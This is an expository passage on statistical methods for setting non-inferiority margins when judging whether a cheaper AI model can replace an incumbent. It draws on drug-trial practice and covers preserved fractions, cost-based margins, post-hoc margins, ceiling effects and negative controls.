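Medicine has no agreed way of choosing a non-inferiority margin. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* (Althunian, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 273 trials and found an explanation of the margin for only 115. In 47 of those, the investigators derived the margin from earlier trials of the comparator, in 42 they relied on expert opinion, and in nine they reused the margin of a similar trial.

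### Keeping a share of the incumbent's advantage

Drug regulators often start with the old drug's advantage over a placebo. The new drug has to keep a stated share of that advantage, called the preserved fraction, and the margin is the rest of the advantage.

In the fixed-margin method, the analyst first pools earlier placebo-controlled trials to get a 95% interval for the old drug's advantage. In an example from EMA, this interval runs from 10 to 16 points on some outcome scale. The analyst takes the lower end, 10, because the true advantage may be no larger than that. A margin of 10 would show only that the new drug beats a placebo. To keep at least 60% of the advantage, the margin has to be (1 − 0.6) × 10 = 4 points. The new trial then needs a 95% interval that rules out a loss of 4 points or more against the old drug. In general, if L is the lower end of the interval and f the preserved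 fraction, the margin is

Δ = (1 − f) × L.

With models, a weak baseline takes the place of the placebo. Suppose the team also runs a small, outdated model on its 1,000 tasks, and that model solves 600. The incumbent solves 266 tasks that the baseline fails, and the baseline solves 26 that the incumbent fails. The incumbent's advantage is 24 pp, with a 95% interval from 21 to 27.

| Preserved fraction | Margin | Result for the team's candidate |
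|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5 pp | non-inferior |
| 80% | 4.2 pp | non-inferior |
| 90% | 2.1 pp | not shown |

The usual fraction in drug trials is half, but the trials that Althunian and colleagues reviewed used fractions from 0 to 85%. Konstan, Ramsey and colleagues (2026), in *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy*, call 50% a starting point for discussion. They add that a very effective comparator may need a tighter margin because patients would have more to lose.

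*A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes, 2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Its example is an injectable drug that prevents an estimated 92.8% of HIV infections among women in sub-Saharan Africa. Under the 50% convention, a new drug would have to prevent at least 73.2% of infections. Earlier placebo-controlled trials required only 30%, which would preserve 13.6% of the injection's effect. A cheaper or more convenient drug that prevented 60% of infections would fail the conventional test, although it could help many people who don't get the injection.

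The stricter recommendation protects people who would otherwise get the better drug, and the looser one helps people who would otherwise get nothing. The team's users are in the first group because they already have the incumbent. Keeping only half of its advantage would let the failure rate rise from 16% to more than 26%.

The result also depends on which baseline the team picks. If the baseline is no model, the incumbent's advantage is its entire accuracy, which is at least 81.7 pp (the lower bound of the 95% interval). Keeping 90% of that allows a loss of 8.2 pp, and the candidate passes easily. A vendor could therefore promise to preserve 90% of the incumbent's advantage and still get a wide margin by choosing a weak baseline. A drug sponsor has less freedom because the placebo is a fixed reference.

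Research on model routers uses almost the same quantity. A router sends each request to either a cheap or an expensive model, and the "performance gap recovered" is

(router's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score).

For the team's candidate, this gives (83 − 60)/(84 − 60), or 96%. This point estimate looks much better than the table above, but using the worst loss in the 95% interval and the smallest plausible advantage, the team can claim only that the candidate preserves about 84% of the advantage. The ratio is also unstable when the two reference models are close in accuracy. If the strong model leads by only 2 pp, a 1 pp change in the candidate's accuracy moves the ratio by 50 pp.

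The synthesis method sets no margin on the outcome scale. It estimates the new drug's advantage over placebo indirectly, by adding the old drug's estimated advantage over placebo to the new drug's estimated difference from the old one. In EMA's example, the old drug is 13 points better than placebo (standard error 1.53) and the new drug is 5 points better than the old one (standard error 3.06), so the combined estimate is 18. The synthesis method combines the standard errors as √(3.06² + 1.53²) = 3.42, which gives a 95% interval of 11.3 to 24.7. The fixed-margin method in effect adds them, which gives 4.59 and an interval of 9.0 to 27.0. The synthesis method is therefore more powerful, but it relies more heavily on the constancy assumption, that the old drug works as well today as it did in the earlier trials. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues note that the traditional version controls the type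 I error only if this assumption holds, while the fixed-margin method tolerates some departures from it.

A team comparing models can avoid the assumption by running all three on the same tasks. For each task, let c, i and b be 1 if the candidate, the incumbent and the baseline succeed, and 0 if they fail. The candidate preserves more than 90% of the advantage if the true average of c − 0.9i − 0.1b is above zero. The team's measured average is +1.4 pp. Its standard error depends on how the three models' failures overlap, but with these totals it is at least about 0.99 pp, so the 95% interval includes zero and the team cannot claim 90%. For 80%, the measured average of c − 0.8i − 0.2b is +3.8 pp and its standard error is at most 1.45 pp, so the interval lies above zero and the team can claim 80%.

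### What the extra errors cost

A preserved fraction gives no indication of what a loss does to users. Another approach is to price the extra failures. If the candidate saves $0.04 on each task and each additional failure costs $2, the net gain per task is

$0.04 − $2 × (loss in accuracy).

This falls to zero at the break-even loss of 0.04/2 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The calculation requires only a ratio, and here one avoided failure is worth the savings on 50 tasks. The cost of an error strongly affects both the margin and the size of the evaluation. The table assumes two equally accurate models that disagree on 13% of tasks, a 5% error rate and 80% power.

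| Cost of one failure | Break-even loss | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4 pp | 500 |
| $2 | 2 pp | 2,010 |
| $20 | 0.2 pp | 201,000 |

Passing at the break-even margin shows only that the switch probably won't lose money. A team that wants to be confident of keeping half the saving needs a margin of 1 pp. The team can also convert the whole interval into dollars. At $2 per failure, its measured 1 pp increase in the failure rate implies a net gain of 2 cents per task, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.5 cents to a gain of 6.5 cents. Over a million tasks, that interval runs from a loss of about $25,000 to a gain of about $65,000.

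The $2 figure is an average across failures, and the candidate's extra failures may have a different average cost. Suppose 99 of every 100 failures cost $1 and one costs $101. If two of every 100 extra failures are the expensive kind, their average cost is $3 and the break-even loss falls to 1.3 pp. An average is a poor guide for rare and serious harms, whose margins a later section treats separately.

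The margin also depends on whose costs are counted. If, of the $2, the team pays 50 cents for a support call and the customer loses $1.50 in time, the team breaks even on its own costs at a loss of 8 pp. At a true loss of 5 pp, the team would gain 1.5 cents per task while its customers lost 7.5 cents. The switch would therefore be acceptable under a margin based only on the team's costs, even though it would leave the team and its customers 6 cents per task worse off overall.

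Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, discusses a similar trade-off in models that choose among given options and pass doubtful cases to a person. A stricter rule sends more cases to review and prevents some wrong actions. It is worth adopting if a wrong action is worse than the extra reviews needed to prevent it. For example, if the rule adds 30 reviews and prevents three wrong actions, a wrong action must be worse than ten reviews. Brom writes that which error is worse "is not a statistical question" and that whoever is accountable for the process must help decide. For a substitution, someone who can speak for the customers should also help decide, just as EMA recommends consulting patient representatives about clinical margins.

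### Percentage points or proportions

A 2 pp margin is absolute. A relative margin could instead require the candidate's success rate to be at least 98% of the incumbent's. If the incumbent solves 84% of tasks, the two rules are close, since the relative margin allows a loss of about 1.7 pp. On a harder set of tasks where the incumbent solves only 30%, the relative margin allows a loss of just 0.6 pp, while the absolute margin still allows 2 pp, or one in fifteen of the incumbent's successes.

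A relative margin can also apply to failures. A rule that failures may rise by at most one eighth allows 2 pp at 84% accuracy, where failures go from 16% to 18%. At 30% accuracy it allows 8.75 pp. (Near 100% accuracy, a fixed margin of 2 pp can double the failures, a problem for the next section.)

The consequences of failures can determine whether the margin should be absolute or relative. If every additional failure costs $2, the total added cost depends on the number of additional failures per task, so an absolute margin fits. If failures go to a support desk that can absorb 12% more work, a relative margin, which limits the proportional increase in failures, makes more sense.

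Preserved fractions raise the same issue, because "preserves half the effect" can describe two very different standards. The 73.2% requirement in the HIV example comes from halving the effect on a logarithmic scale. People taking the injection become infected at 7.2% of the rate expected without it, and the square root of 0.072 is 0.268, which corresponds to an efficacy of 73.2%. Halving the 92.8% efficacy directly would require only 46.4%.

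The incumbent's expected accuracy matters even for an absolute margin. EMA warns that a margin may no longer be appropriate if the comparator performs differently from what the sponsor assumed when setting it. If a team agreed to a 2 pp margin because it expected the incumbent to fail 16% of the time, but the incumbent fails on 4% of the new sample, the team should reconsider the margin before looking at the candidate's results.

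### Round numbers, feasible margins and borrowed ones

Many margins for models are round numbers, such as the 2 pp in *CoVeR* and the 5 pp that Guo and colleagues used for their puzzles. A round number is easy to remember, and a reader will be less suspicious of 2 pp than of 2.9 pp, but it doesn't show what a loss of that size would do.

Brom gives a different reason for a 2-point margin. On 2,000 items, an accuracy near 95% has a 95% interval of about one point on each side, and Brom concludes that 2 points is the smallest margin a paired comparison can show. Brom acknowledges that it based this margin on measurement resolution, not cost, and recommends a smaller one for anyone for whom a wrong action is expensive.

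Even as a measure of resolution, 2 percentage points is only roughly right. Brom cites an interval for one model's accuracy, but the precision of a paired comparison depends on how often the models disagree. Two models that are both 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of items. At that rate, a 2-point margin on 2,000 items gives about 81% power with a 95% interval. If they disagree on 5%, a 1.4-point margin gives about the same power.

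The larger problem is that this reasoning favours small evaluations. With 100 tasks and 13% discordance, the smallest margin that gives 80% power is about 10 percentage points. The team could justify a wider margin by collecting less data, which undoes the non-inferiority test's incentive to collect more.

Other developers cite medical trials as precedents. Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, test whether a detector of AI-generated speech from the company Resemble AI is equally accurate for different topics and speakers. They use a margin of 2 pp with a 99% interval and compare it with three trials:

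| Trial | What the margin applied to | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| AMPLIFY | recurrent blood clots or death | 3.5 pp |
| CAP-IT | children with pneumonia needing more antibiotics | 8 pp |
| SECOND-LINE | HIV patients with a suppressed virus | 12 pp |

Müller and colleagues point out that 2 pp is tighter than all of these margins, but this shows little about whether 2 pp is acceptable for a speech detector. An extra course of antibiotics and a missed fraud attempt have different consequences. Even among the trials, the margins vary more than threefold, and the trial whose outcome included deaths has the strictest. A developer can borrow the trials' method of relating a margin to consequences, but not their numbers.

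Müller and colleagues also note that random halves of a group of recordings sometimes fail their test because of sampling noise alone, which they take as a sign that the margin is demanding. It is demanding for groups of 1,280 recordings, but a small sample does not benefit the detector's users.

### Whether savings may widen the margin

EMA's draft takes a position on each of these justifications. In August 2026, EMA still listed the draft as "Draft: consultation closed", but it had already marked as superseded one of the two texts the draft is meant to replace, EMA's *Switching between superiority and non-inferiority* (2000).

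EMA accepts preserved fractions as a safeguard when the aim is to show that a drug beats a placebo. To show that the drug is an acceptable replacement, the sponsor also has to consider what losing the rest of the effect would mean for patients. A replacement for a drug with a very large effect could lose half of that effect and still beat a placebo, but the loss could be serious. The same objection applies to the 10.5 pp margin that the team gets by preserving 50%.

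EMA also rejects margins that a sponsor picks because a trial can achieve them. If no feasible trial could rule out a relevant loss, the sponsor should admit that it cannot meet the usual standard. A team is in this position if each error costs $20 and its budget covers 2,000 tasks. It cannot show that the loss is below 0.2 pp, even if it adopts a 2 pp margin.

The third rule is harder to apply to models. Under it, a sponsor planning a trial may not use expected advantages, such as convenience or fewer side effects, to justify a wider margin than usual. But a lower price is the reason for replacing an expensive model with a cheap one. If the candidate cost the same and had no other advantage, no one would accept any loss. On this view, every margin above zero already allows for some other advantage. Althunian and colleagues similarly describe a margin as the part of the old drug's effect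 that stakeholders are willing to give up for other advantages.

EMA lets advantages count only after a trial has demonstrated them. A modest loss of efficacy may then be acceptable in the overall assessment of benefits and risks. Part of the concern is that the sponsor might widen the margin for an advantage that never materialises. This is less of a concern with models because the team knows the list prices beforehand, but a cheaper model may write longer answers or need more retries. If that cuts the saving from 4 cents to 2.5 cents, the break-even loss falls from 2 pp to 1.25 pp. The team can measure the real saving on the same tasks it uses to measure accuracy.

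A stronger reason to keep price out of the margin is that including it would make a claim about quality depend on price. Suppose the incumbent costs 5 cents per task and the candidate 1 cent. The break-even loss is 2 pp, and the team's candidate fails at that margin. If the incumbent's supplier then doubles its price, the saving rises to 9 cents and the break-even loss to 4.5 pp. The higher price may well make switching sensible, but the candidate now passes a test of quality although neither model has changed.

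Separating two claims avoids this confusion. "The candidate is nearly as good" needs a margin that reflects how much loss matters to users, whatever the price. "The switch is worth it" may weigh the saving against the loss, provided the team states both and counts any burden on others. EMA similarly recommends one endpoint for a drug's efficacy and another on which the new drug must be superior. Brom does the same for models, reporting an "efficiency gain" only when a method is non-inferior at the fixed margin and a separate 95% interval shows that it uses less of some resource. Brom also distinguishes a clean gain from a trade-off, in which use of one resource falls because use of another rises.

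The case for widening the margin to save money is weakest when the people who suffer the errors get none of the savings. A hospital may save money by using a cheaper model to summarise patients' records, but that does not make an omitted allergy more acceptable to the patient. The team may widen its margin if users share the savings, for example through lower prices, and would accept more errors in return.

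### Margins chosen after the data

Suppose the team's users would accept any loss below 2 pp, and the candidate's true loss is exactly 2 pp. With 1,000 tasks and 13% discordance, a team that tests only at a 2 pp margin accepts this candidate 5% of the time. If it falls back on a 3 pp margin whenever the first test fails, it accepts the candidate 22% of the time. With a 5 pp fallback, it does so 84% of the time. The claim that the loss is below 3 or 5 pp would be true, but the team would no longer protect its users from a loss they find unacceptable.

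*What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) links this problem to the correlation between the margin and the data. If the margin is independent of the data, the type I error rate stays at α, even if the analyst sets the margin after collecting the data. The more the results influence the margin, the more the error rate rises. In the extreme case, the analyst chooses the smallest margin at which the test passes, so the test always passes and passing is no evidence that the cheaper model is an acceptable substitute.

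The smallest passing margin is still useful if the analyst reports it as a measurement. For the team it is 2.87 pp at the one-sided 5% level, which is the lower end of the 90% interval with its sign reversed. A buyer can then accept the candidate if they can tolerate a drop of 3 pp, but not if they can tolerate only 2 pp.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one. Ferrara altered the internal computations of language models and asked the models whether anything had changed. The score was the AUROC, here the probability that a model gives a higher detection score to an altered run than to an unaltered one, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5, and the result across 11,216 paired trials was about 0.5007. The tightest margin the data support is 0.15 pp above chance. Few readers would call an effect that small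 important, so the lack of a chosen margin hardly matters. Readers will disagree about the team's 2.87 pp, and the bound alone cannot settle whether that loss is acceptable.

The same approach would give a fuller account of a trial that narrowly misses its margin. Konstan and colleagues describe a trial of liprotamase, an enzyme for people with cystic fibrosis, with a margin of 15 percentage points for fat absorption. The 95% interval extended to a loss of 16 points, so the trial did not show non-inferiority. The investigators could not properly move the margin to 17 points, but readers can still learn from the interval that a much larger loss is unlikely.

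Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that analysts should report such a bound, which they call a data-dependent margin, in place of a test result. If the analyst fixes the error level α in advance, the true loss is below the bound with probability at least 1 − α. This is compatible with the warning that the test at this margin always passes, because the two statements describe different error rates. In 100 repetitions of the evaluation at α = 5%, about five would give a bound below the true loss. The test should fail in those five, but it would pass in all 100, so its error rate among the cases where it should fail is 100%.

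Koobs and Koning then prove a guarantee for any decision whose cost never falls as the true loss grows. With probability at least 1 − α, the decision's actual cost is no higher than its cost calculated at the bound, even if someone chooses the decision after seeing the data. For the team, a loss of 2.87 pp at $2 per failure costs 5.7 cents per task, more than the 4 cents the switch saves, so the guarantee does not support switching. A buyer with the same tasks and saving, but whose failures cost $1, would lose at most 2.9 cents and keep at least 1.1. Both buyers can use the same published bound to decide, which a pass or fail result at 2 pp would not allow.

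Koobs and Koning also show that an ordinary test is enough only when the cost depends solely on whether the loss exceeds the margin. For example, a contract might impose a fixed penalty if accuracy falls by more than 2 pp. Most costs rise gradually as the loss grows, and Koobs and Koning suspect this is why people find it so hard to name a single margin.

The guarantee does not allow the analyst to choose the error level after seeing the results, for example by calculating bounds at 10%, 5% and 2.5% and presenting the most convenient one. Koobs and Koning use e-values to allow this choice. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data. If the null hypothesis is true, its average is at most 1, so it can reach 20 at most 5% of the time. Their method finds the smallest margin at which the e-value reaches 1/α. These bounds remain valid in an average sense when the analyst picks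 the level after seeing them all, meaning that the actual error rate divided by the stated level averages at most 1.

This freedom makes the bounds wider. A simple e-value for the team's data, shown in the last column below, compares the probability of the measured difference if the true loss were zero with its probability if the loss equalled the margin.

| Error level | Bound if the level is fixed in advance | Bound if the level is chosen afterwards |
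|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.46 pp | 3.64 pp |
| 5% | 2.87 pp | 3.96 pp |
| 2.5% | 3.23 pp | 4.25 pp |

Evaluators can combine e-values from independent evaluations by multiplying them. If one sample of tasks gives an e-value of 5 against a loss of 3 pp or more, and a separate sample gives 4, the combined e-value is 20, which is enough for a claim at the 5% level.

Koobs and Koning cite an objection to data-dependent margins from Ng, who argued that an identical repeat of the experiment would pass at the reported margin only half the time, so the method is fit for exploration but not for confirmation. They answer that a procedure should be judged by the decisions it supports. That is a good answer for a buyer who knows what errors cost, but it is less convincing when a vendor announces that its cheaper model is "as good", because the vendor can decide that 2.87 pp is negligible after seeing the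 figure. EMA also notes that drawing conclusions from the observed interval can inflate errors when a trial formally tests secondary outcomes too, unless the sponsor plans for it. A vendor can address the concern about choosing a margin after seeing the result by publishing a dated margin, with its reason, before the evaluation, and then reporting the bound alongside the verdict.

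## Ceiling effects and whether a benchmark can tell the models apart

A team can publish its margin in advance, test thousands of tasks and still accept a bad candidate, because the evaluation may lack assay sensitivity, the ability to show a difference where one exists. Suppose the candidate's true success rate is 80%, 4 pp below the incumbent's 84%, and the scoring script gives the wrong verdict on a random quarter of the answers. The incumbent's measured score becomes 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 67%. The candidate's becomes 65%, so the measured loss is only 2 pp, and with enough tasks the candidate passes a 3 pp margin that it should fail. (A judge model that grades inconsistently has the same effect.)

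The faulty script does not make a false claim of superiority more likely. If the models are equally good, both score 67%, and the test wrongly declares the candidate better no more often than α allows. If the candidate is better, the script makes this harder to prove, but nobody adopts a worse model as a result. EMA calls this a crucial difference between superiority and non-inferiority comparisons. A vendor has a reason to fix its scoring if it wants to prove superiority, but gains from leaving it broken if it wants to prove non-inferiority. Testing more tasks does not help the buyer, since it only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

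### What a ceiling does to the margin

A benchmark is also less sensitive when both models solve nearly every item, which is called a ceiling effect. Suppose 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are so easy that both models always solve them, so only the other 100 can tell the models apart. A margin of 2 pp on the whole benchmark is 20 items, which allows a loss of 20 pp on those 100. If the incumbent solves 60 of them and the candidate solves 42, their overall scores are 96.0% and 94.2%. The loss of 1.8 pp is within the margin, even though the candidate solves 30% fewer of the hard items.

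A fall from 97% to 95% is similar. Suppose that on 2,000 tasks the incumbent fails 60 and the candidate fails 100, with 60 losses and 20 gains. The 95% interval for the net difference runs from −2.87 to −1.13 pp, so the candidate passes a 3 pp margin even though failures rise by two thirds. Such a test also needs fewer tasks near the ceiling. With 4% discordance, an equally good candidate needs about 275 tasks for an 80% chance of passing at 3 pp, compared with 890 at the 13% discordance of the team's models.

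Doubleword, which sells access to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, says on its *Model Evals* page that the model "delivers equivalent accuracy to GPT-5.2 at one-fifth the cost" on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In its results from February 2026, Qwen answered 1,266 of 1,319 questions correctly (96.0%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 1,278 (96.9%). Doubleword did not run an equivalence test. Given these totals, the models disagreed on between 12 and 94 questions, and anywhere in that range the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would satisfy a 3 pp margin. But Qwen made 53 errors to GPT-5.2's 41, which is 29% more, and the upper limit of the 95% interval for that increase is between 50% and 94%, depending on how many errors the models share. The much smaller Qwen3-30B trails GPT-5.2 by only 2.2 pp but makes 71% more errors.

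Whether a high score is a problem depends on what the items represent. If they are a fair sample of the team's own requests, a loss of 2 percentage points means two more failures per hundred requests, and the team only has to decide whether it can accept that. If the benchmark is meant to measure something broader, such as mathematical ability, the easy items shrink the gap between the models' scores, and the result does not apply to harder work.

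### How many benchmarks are saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated, including 14 as very highly saturated. The share with either rating was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, although the sample included only four private ones.

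These counts depend heavily on how the index measures uncertainty. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the standard error of that gap, but calculates the standard error as if a benchmark of n items had only √n. Akhtar and colleagues do this so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate. MMLU, with 14,042 questions, is therefore treated as having about 118. At scores near 90%, the index would rate it highly saturated whenever the top five models are within about 2.3 pp of each other. With the real number of questions, that gap is more than six standard errors. Switching to the full item count hardly changes the ranking of the 60 benchmarks (the correlation is 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stay in the same category.

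The figure of 29 therefore indicates how crowded the top scores are, and many of these benchmarks could still separate two particular models in a paired test. The index also covers only the five best models, and a cheap candidate may score well below them, in a range where the benchmark can still tell models apart.

Developers have responded to ceiling effects by dropping the easiest benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several frontier models score above 90 on MMLU, and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A vendor whose cheap model does well on MMLU may therefore have no published score from a current top model to compare it with.

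### Harder items

The most direct remedy is to use items that the models do not both solve. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a new version of the company's coding benchmark, with larger tasks and stricter grading. On version 1.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and SWE-2 scored 50.0%, a gap of 4.6 points. On version 2.0, they scored 45.5% and 23.9%, a gap of 21.6 points. SWE-2 fell from third to last of the six models listed.

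Neither model was near 100% on the older version, so a middling score does not guarantee that a benchmark separates models well. The new version also covers more kinds of work, including security patches, so the wider gap may come partly from the different skills it tests and not just from its difficulty. The more relevant version for a buyer is the one closer to the work the model will do.

If users mostly send easy requests, a benchmark of hard requests will exaggerate the loss they experience. The team can keep a representative sample for the overall claim and add a separate sample of hard requests with its own margin. It must not select the hard requests based on the incumbent's failures. In the team's 1,000 tasks, the incumbent failed 160, and the candidate solved 60 of those, so the candidate would win 60 to 0 on that subset. On the tasks the candidate failed, the incumbent would win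 70 to 0. The team can avoid this bias by using a third model or human ratings of difficulty to select the hard requests.

Dropping the items that both models always solve adds no evidence. In the example with 900 easy items, suppose the models disagree on 40 of the 1,000. With a 2 pp margin, the team needs about 620 items, 62 of them hard, for 80% power if the candidate is equally good. Removing the easy items raises the disagreement rate from 4% to 40% and the equivalent margin from 2 to 20 pp, so the team still needs 62 hard items. Removing them is still useful because the team must then state openly that it would accept a 20 pp loss on hard tasks. If it considers that loss too large and keeps a 2 pp margin on hard items, it needs about 6,200 of them.

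### Margins that tighten near the ceiling

Another remedy is to change the scale of the margin. A relative margin on failures limits the error ratio, which is 5/3 = 1.67 for a fall from 97% to 95% but only 1.125 for a fall from 84% to 82%. The odds ratio, which compares failures per success, is almost the same as the error ratio near the ceiling (1.70 for the fall from 97% to 95%), but a margin on the odds ratio is also strict near zero, where a loss of 2 pp can remove most of a model's successes.

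Both scales can be very demanding when failures are rare. Quartagno, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials*, propose choosing a whole curve in advance, which they call a non-inferiority frontier. For every failure rate the standard treatment might turn out to have, the frontier gives the largest acceptable rate for the new one. A fixed difference and a fixed ratio are two possible frontiers. Their own suggestion usually lies between these and keeps the following quantity constant:

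arcsin √(largest acceptable failure rate) − arcsin √(incumbent's failure rate).

If the team accepts a rise in failures from 16% to 18%, the constant is 0.4381 − 0.4115 = 0.0266. For an incumbent that fails 3% of the time, arcsin √0.03 is 0.1741. Adding 0.0266 gives 0.2007, and the square of its sine is 0.0397, so the candidate may fail up to 3.97% of the time, a margin of 0.97 pp. The table compares four rules that all allow a loss of 2 pp when the incumbent succeeds 84% of the time. The last column assumes equally good models, 4% discordance, a 5% error rate and 80% power.

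| Rule | Margin at 80% | Margin at 90% | Margin at 97% | Tasks needed at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed difference | 2.00 pp | 2.00 pp | 2.00 pp | 620 |
| Arcsine frontier | 2.17 pp | 1.65 pp | 0.97 pp | 2,600 |
| Fixed odds ratio (1.15) | 2.37 pp | 1.35 pp | 0.44 pp | 12,700 |
| Fixed error ratio (1.125) | 2.50 pp | 1.25 pp | 0.38 pp | 17,600 |

At 97%, the arcsine rule allows failures to rise by about a third, and the fixed difference allows two thirds. Stricter scales also require larger samples in unpaired trials. For a standard treatment that fails 5% of the time and a limit of 10%, Quartagno and colleagues calculate that a trial needs 400 patients per group on the difference scale, 568 on the arcsine scale and 832 on the ratio scale.

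The ISAR-SAFE trial shows why it matters whether a margin is judged as a difference or a ratio. Far fewer patients in the control group had the bad outcome than the investigators expected. The result easily met the planned margin for the absolute difference in risk, but it was also compatible with a threefold increase in risk, so the investigators did not conclude non-inferiority. The same problem arises when a benchmark turns out to be too easy.

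In the OVIVA trial of antibiotics for bone and joint infections, by contrast, more treatments failed than expected. The investigators had expected 5% to fail and were willing to accept 10% with oral drugs, but the observed failure rate, pooled across both groups, was 12.5%. With that as the control rate, keeping the 5-point difference would have allowed 17.5% with oral drugs, and keeping the twofold ratio would have allowed 25%. The investigators settled on 20%, close to the arcsine frontier's 19.5%. This agreement in one trial modestly supports the curve, which is based on statistical convenience rather than anyone's costs.

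A team should choose the curve before it sees the incumbent's score. Even then, the margin depends on the data, because the team reads it off the curve after seeing that score. Quartagno and colleagues find that this slightly raises the type I error rate on the difference scale, and they suggest a slightly stricter significance level to compensate.

### A third arm that the test must reject

Stricter margins do not show whether an evaluation can detect a real difference. A drug trial can check this by including a placebo as a third arm, because the old drug should beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. If it does not, the trial has probably lost its sensitivity, and similar results for the old and new drugs are only weak evidence that they are equally effective.

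The team has already run such an arm, its outdated baseline model, which shows that the evaluation can detect a gap of 24 pp. But the team wants to rule out a loss of 2 or 3 pp, which the same evaluation could miss. A better check is a negative control, a model that the team knows from other evidence to be worse by slightly more than the margin, perhaps a heavily compressed copy that users complained about. If this model also passes the non-inferiority test, the evaluation cannot support the claim for the candidate.

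A very small evaluation would reject the negative control because it rejects nearly every model, so the team also needs a control that should pass, such as a second run of the incumbent.

In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) tested five variants of a small language model for equivalence. Each variant sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, but chooses them differently. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. All ten pairs of variants were equivalent within about 1 point of perplexity (0.03 on the underlying loss). The control, a standard router, fell outside that margin with a loss 0.033 below the best variant's, which they cite as evidence that the measurement was sensitive enough. This was a demanding check because the difference was close to the margin. The control was better than the variants, which is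 acceptable in an equivalence test because it should reject differences in both directions, but a non-inferiority test would rightly let a better model pass. Their hash-based router, which assigns text without learning, would have been a suitable control for a non-inferiority test. Its perplexity was 36.04 in a single run, while none of the 15 runs of the five variants exceeded 34.72.

Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested a substitution more directly. At Microsoft, they had four models turn 635 written rules for routing customers' calls and messages into executable workflows, one per rule. They wanted to know whether a cheaper model, GPT-5.3-chat, could match the reasoning model GPT-5.2 if ordinary software built part of each workflow. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked each workflow as valid or not.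 Before the test, they set the margin at ±5 points.

| Comparison | Difference (pp) | 90% interval | Equivalent at ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat with the new system, against GPT-5.2 with one long prompt | +0.8 | −2.0 to +3.6 | yes |
| GPT-5.3-chat with the new system, against Claude Opus 4.6 with one long prompt | −3.5 | −6.4 to −0.5 | not shown |
| GPT-4.1 in its best setup, against GPT-5.2 with one long prompt | −8.4 | −11.8 to −4.9 | not shown |

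GPT-4.1 is a negative control, since the same test on the same number of rules accepted another model and rejected this one. The rejection is evidence of assay sensitivity, because it shows that the judge's marks can register a gap of 8 points. Iyer and colleagues present it as evidence that the test had enough power, but power in an equivalence test is the chance of accepting a model that really is equivalent, and rejecting GPT-4.1 is no evidence of that.

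The difficulty of the rules made it easier to tell the models apart. With one long prompt, GPT-5.3-chat got the conditions exactly right for about 93% of the simplest rules, those with one or two condition-action pairs, and for almost none of the rules with more than 15 pairs. If the benchmark had included only the simplest rules, no alternative could have beaten it by more than about 7 points.

The claim of equivalence is still fragile. On exact matches of the conditions, which a program checks without a judge, GPT-5.3-chat with the new system scored 82.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 87.2%. A measured loss of 5 points cannot pass a 5-point margin, although the program also penalises some structures that are logically equivalent to the correct ones. The 635 rules come from templates in seven families, and when Iyer and colleagues allow for this grouping, a single model's score is uncertain by 15 to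 25 points either way. If the difference between the models also varies from family to family, the interval of −2.0 to +3.6 is too narrow. The comparison also gives the new system only to the cheaper model. With the same system, GPT-5.2 scores 84.1%, 3.5 points ahead.

### Equality at the bottom of a scale

A floor effect is the reverse of a ceiling effect. If an incumbent solves only 4% of the items, no candidate can score 5 pp lower, so every model is non-inferior at a 5 pp margin, even one that solves nothing. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, tests whether models do equally well in both languages within 10 pp. It reports equivalence for 12 "non-floor" models, which excludes models that fail almost everything in either language. Paired tests still detected differences of up to 4.8 pp between the languages for four of the 12.

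*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) reports equality among models that all scored badly. Forty-seven volunteers rated ten models' answers to 62 open-ended questions, giving 29,140 ratings. They rated how faithfully each answer matched one written by experts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study converts these ratings into a deviation, from 0% for a perfect match to 100% for the worst possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had deviations of 47.0% and 49.4%, and the other eight models fell between 77.6% and 80.5%. The paper calls this band a ceiling, but it is near the bottom of the quality scale, with average ratings of 1.8 to 1.9.

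They tested all 28 pairs among the eight models and report that every pair was equivalent within 5 pp, and 24 pairs within 3 pp. The method they describe, an unpaired test on the 62 questions, does not quite support this. Based on the published intervals, the 90% interval for the gap between Llama (77.6%) and DeepSeek (80.5%) would extend to about 6.6 pp, so that pair should fail at the 5 pp margin. A paired test would probably find them equivalent, because the models' deviations are strongly correlated across questions (0.85 to 0.95).

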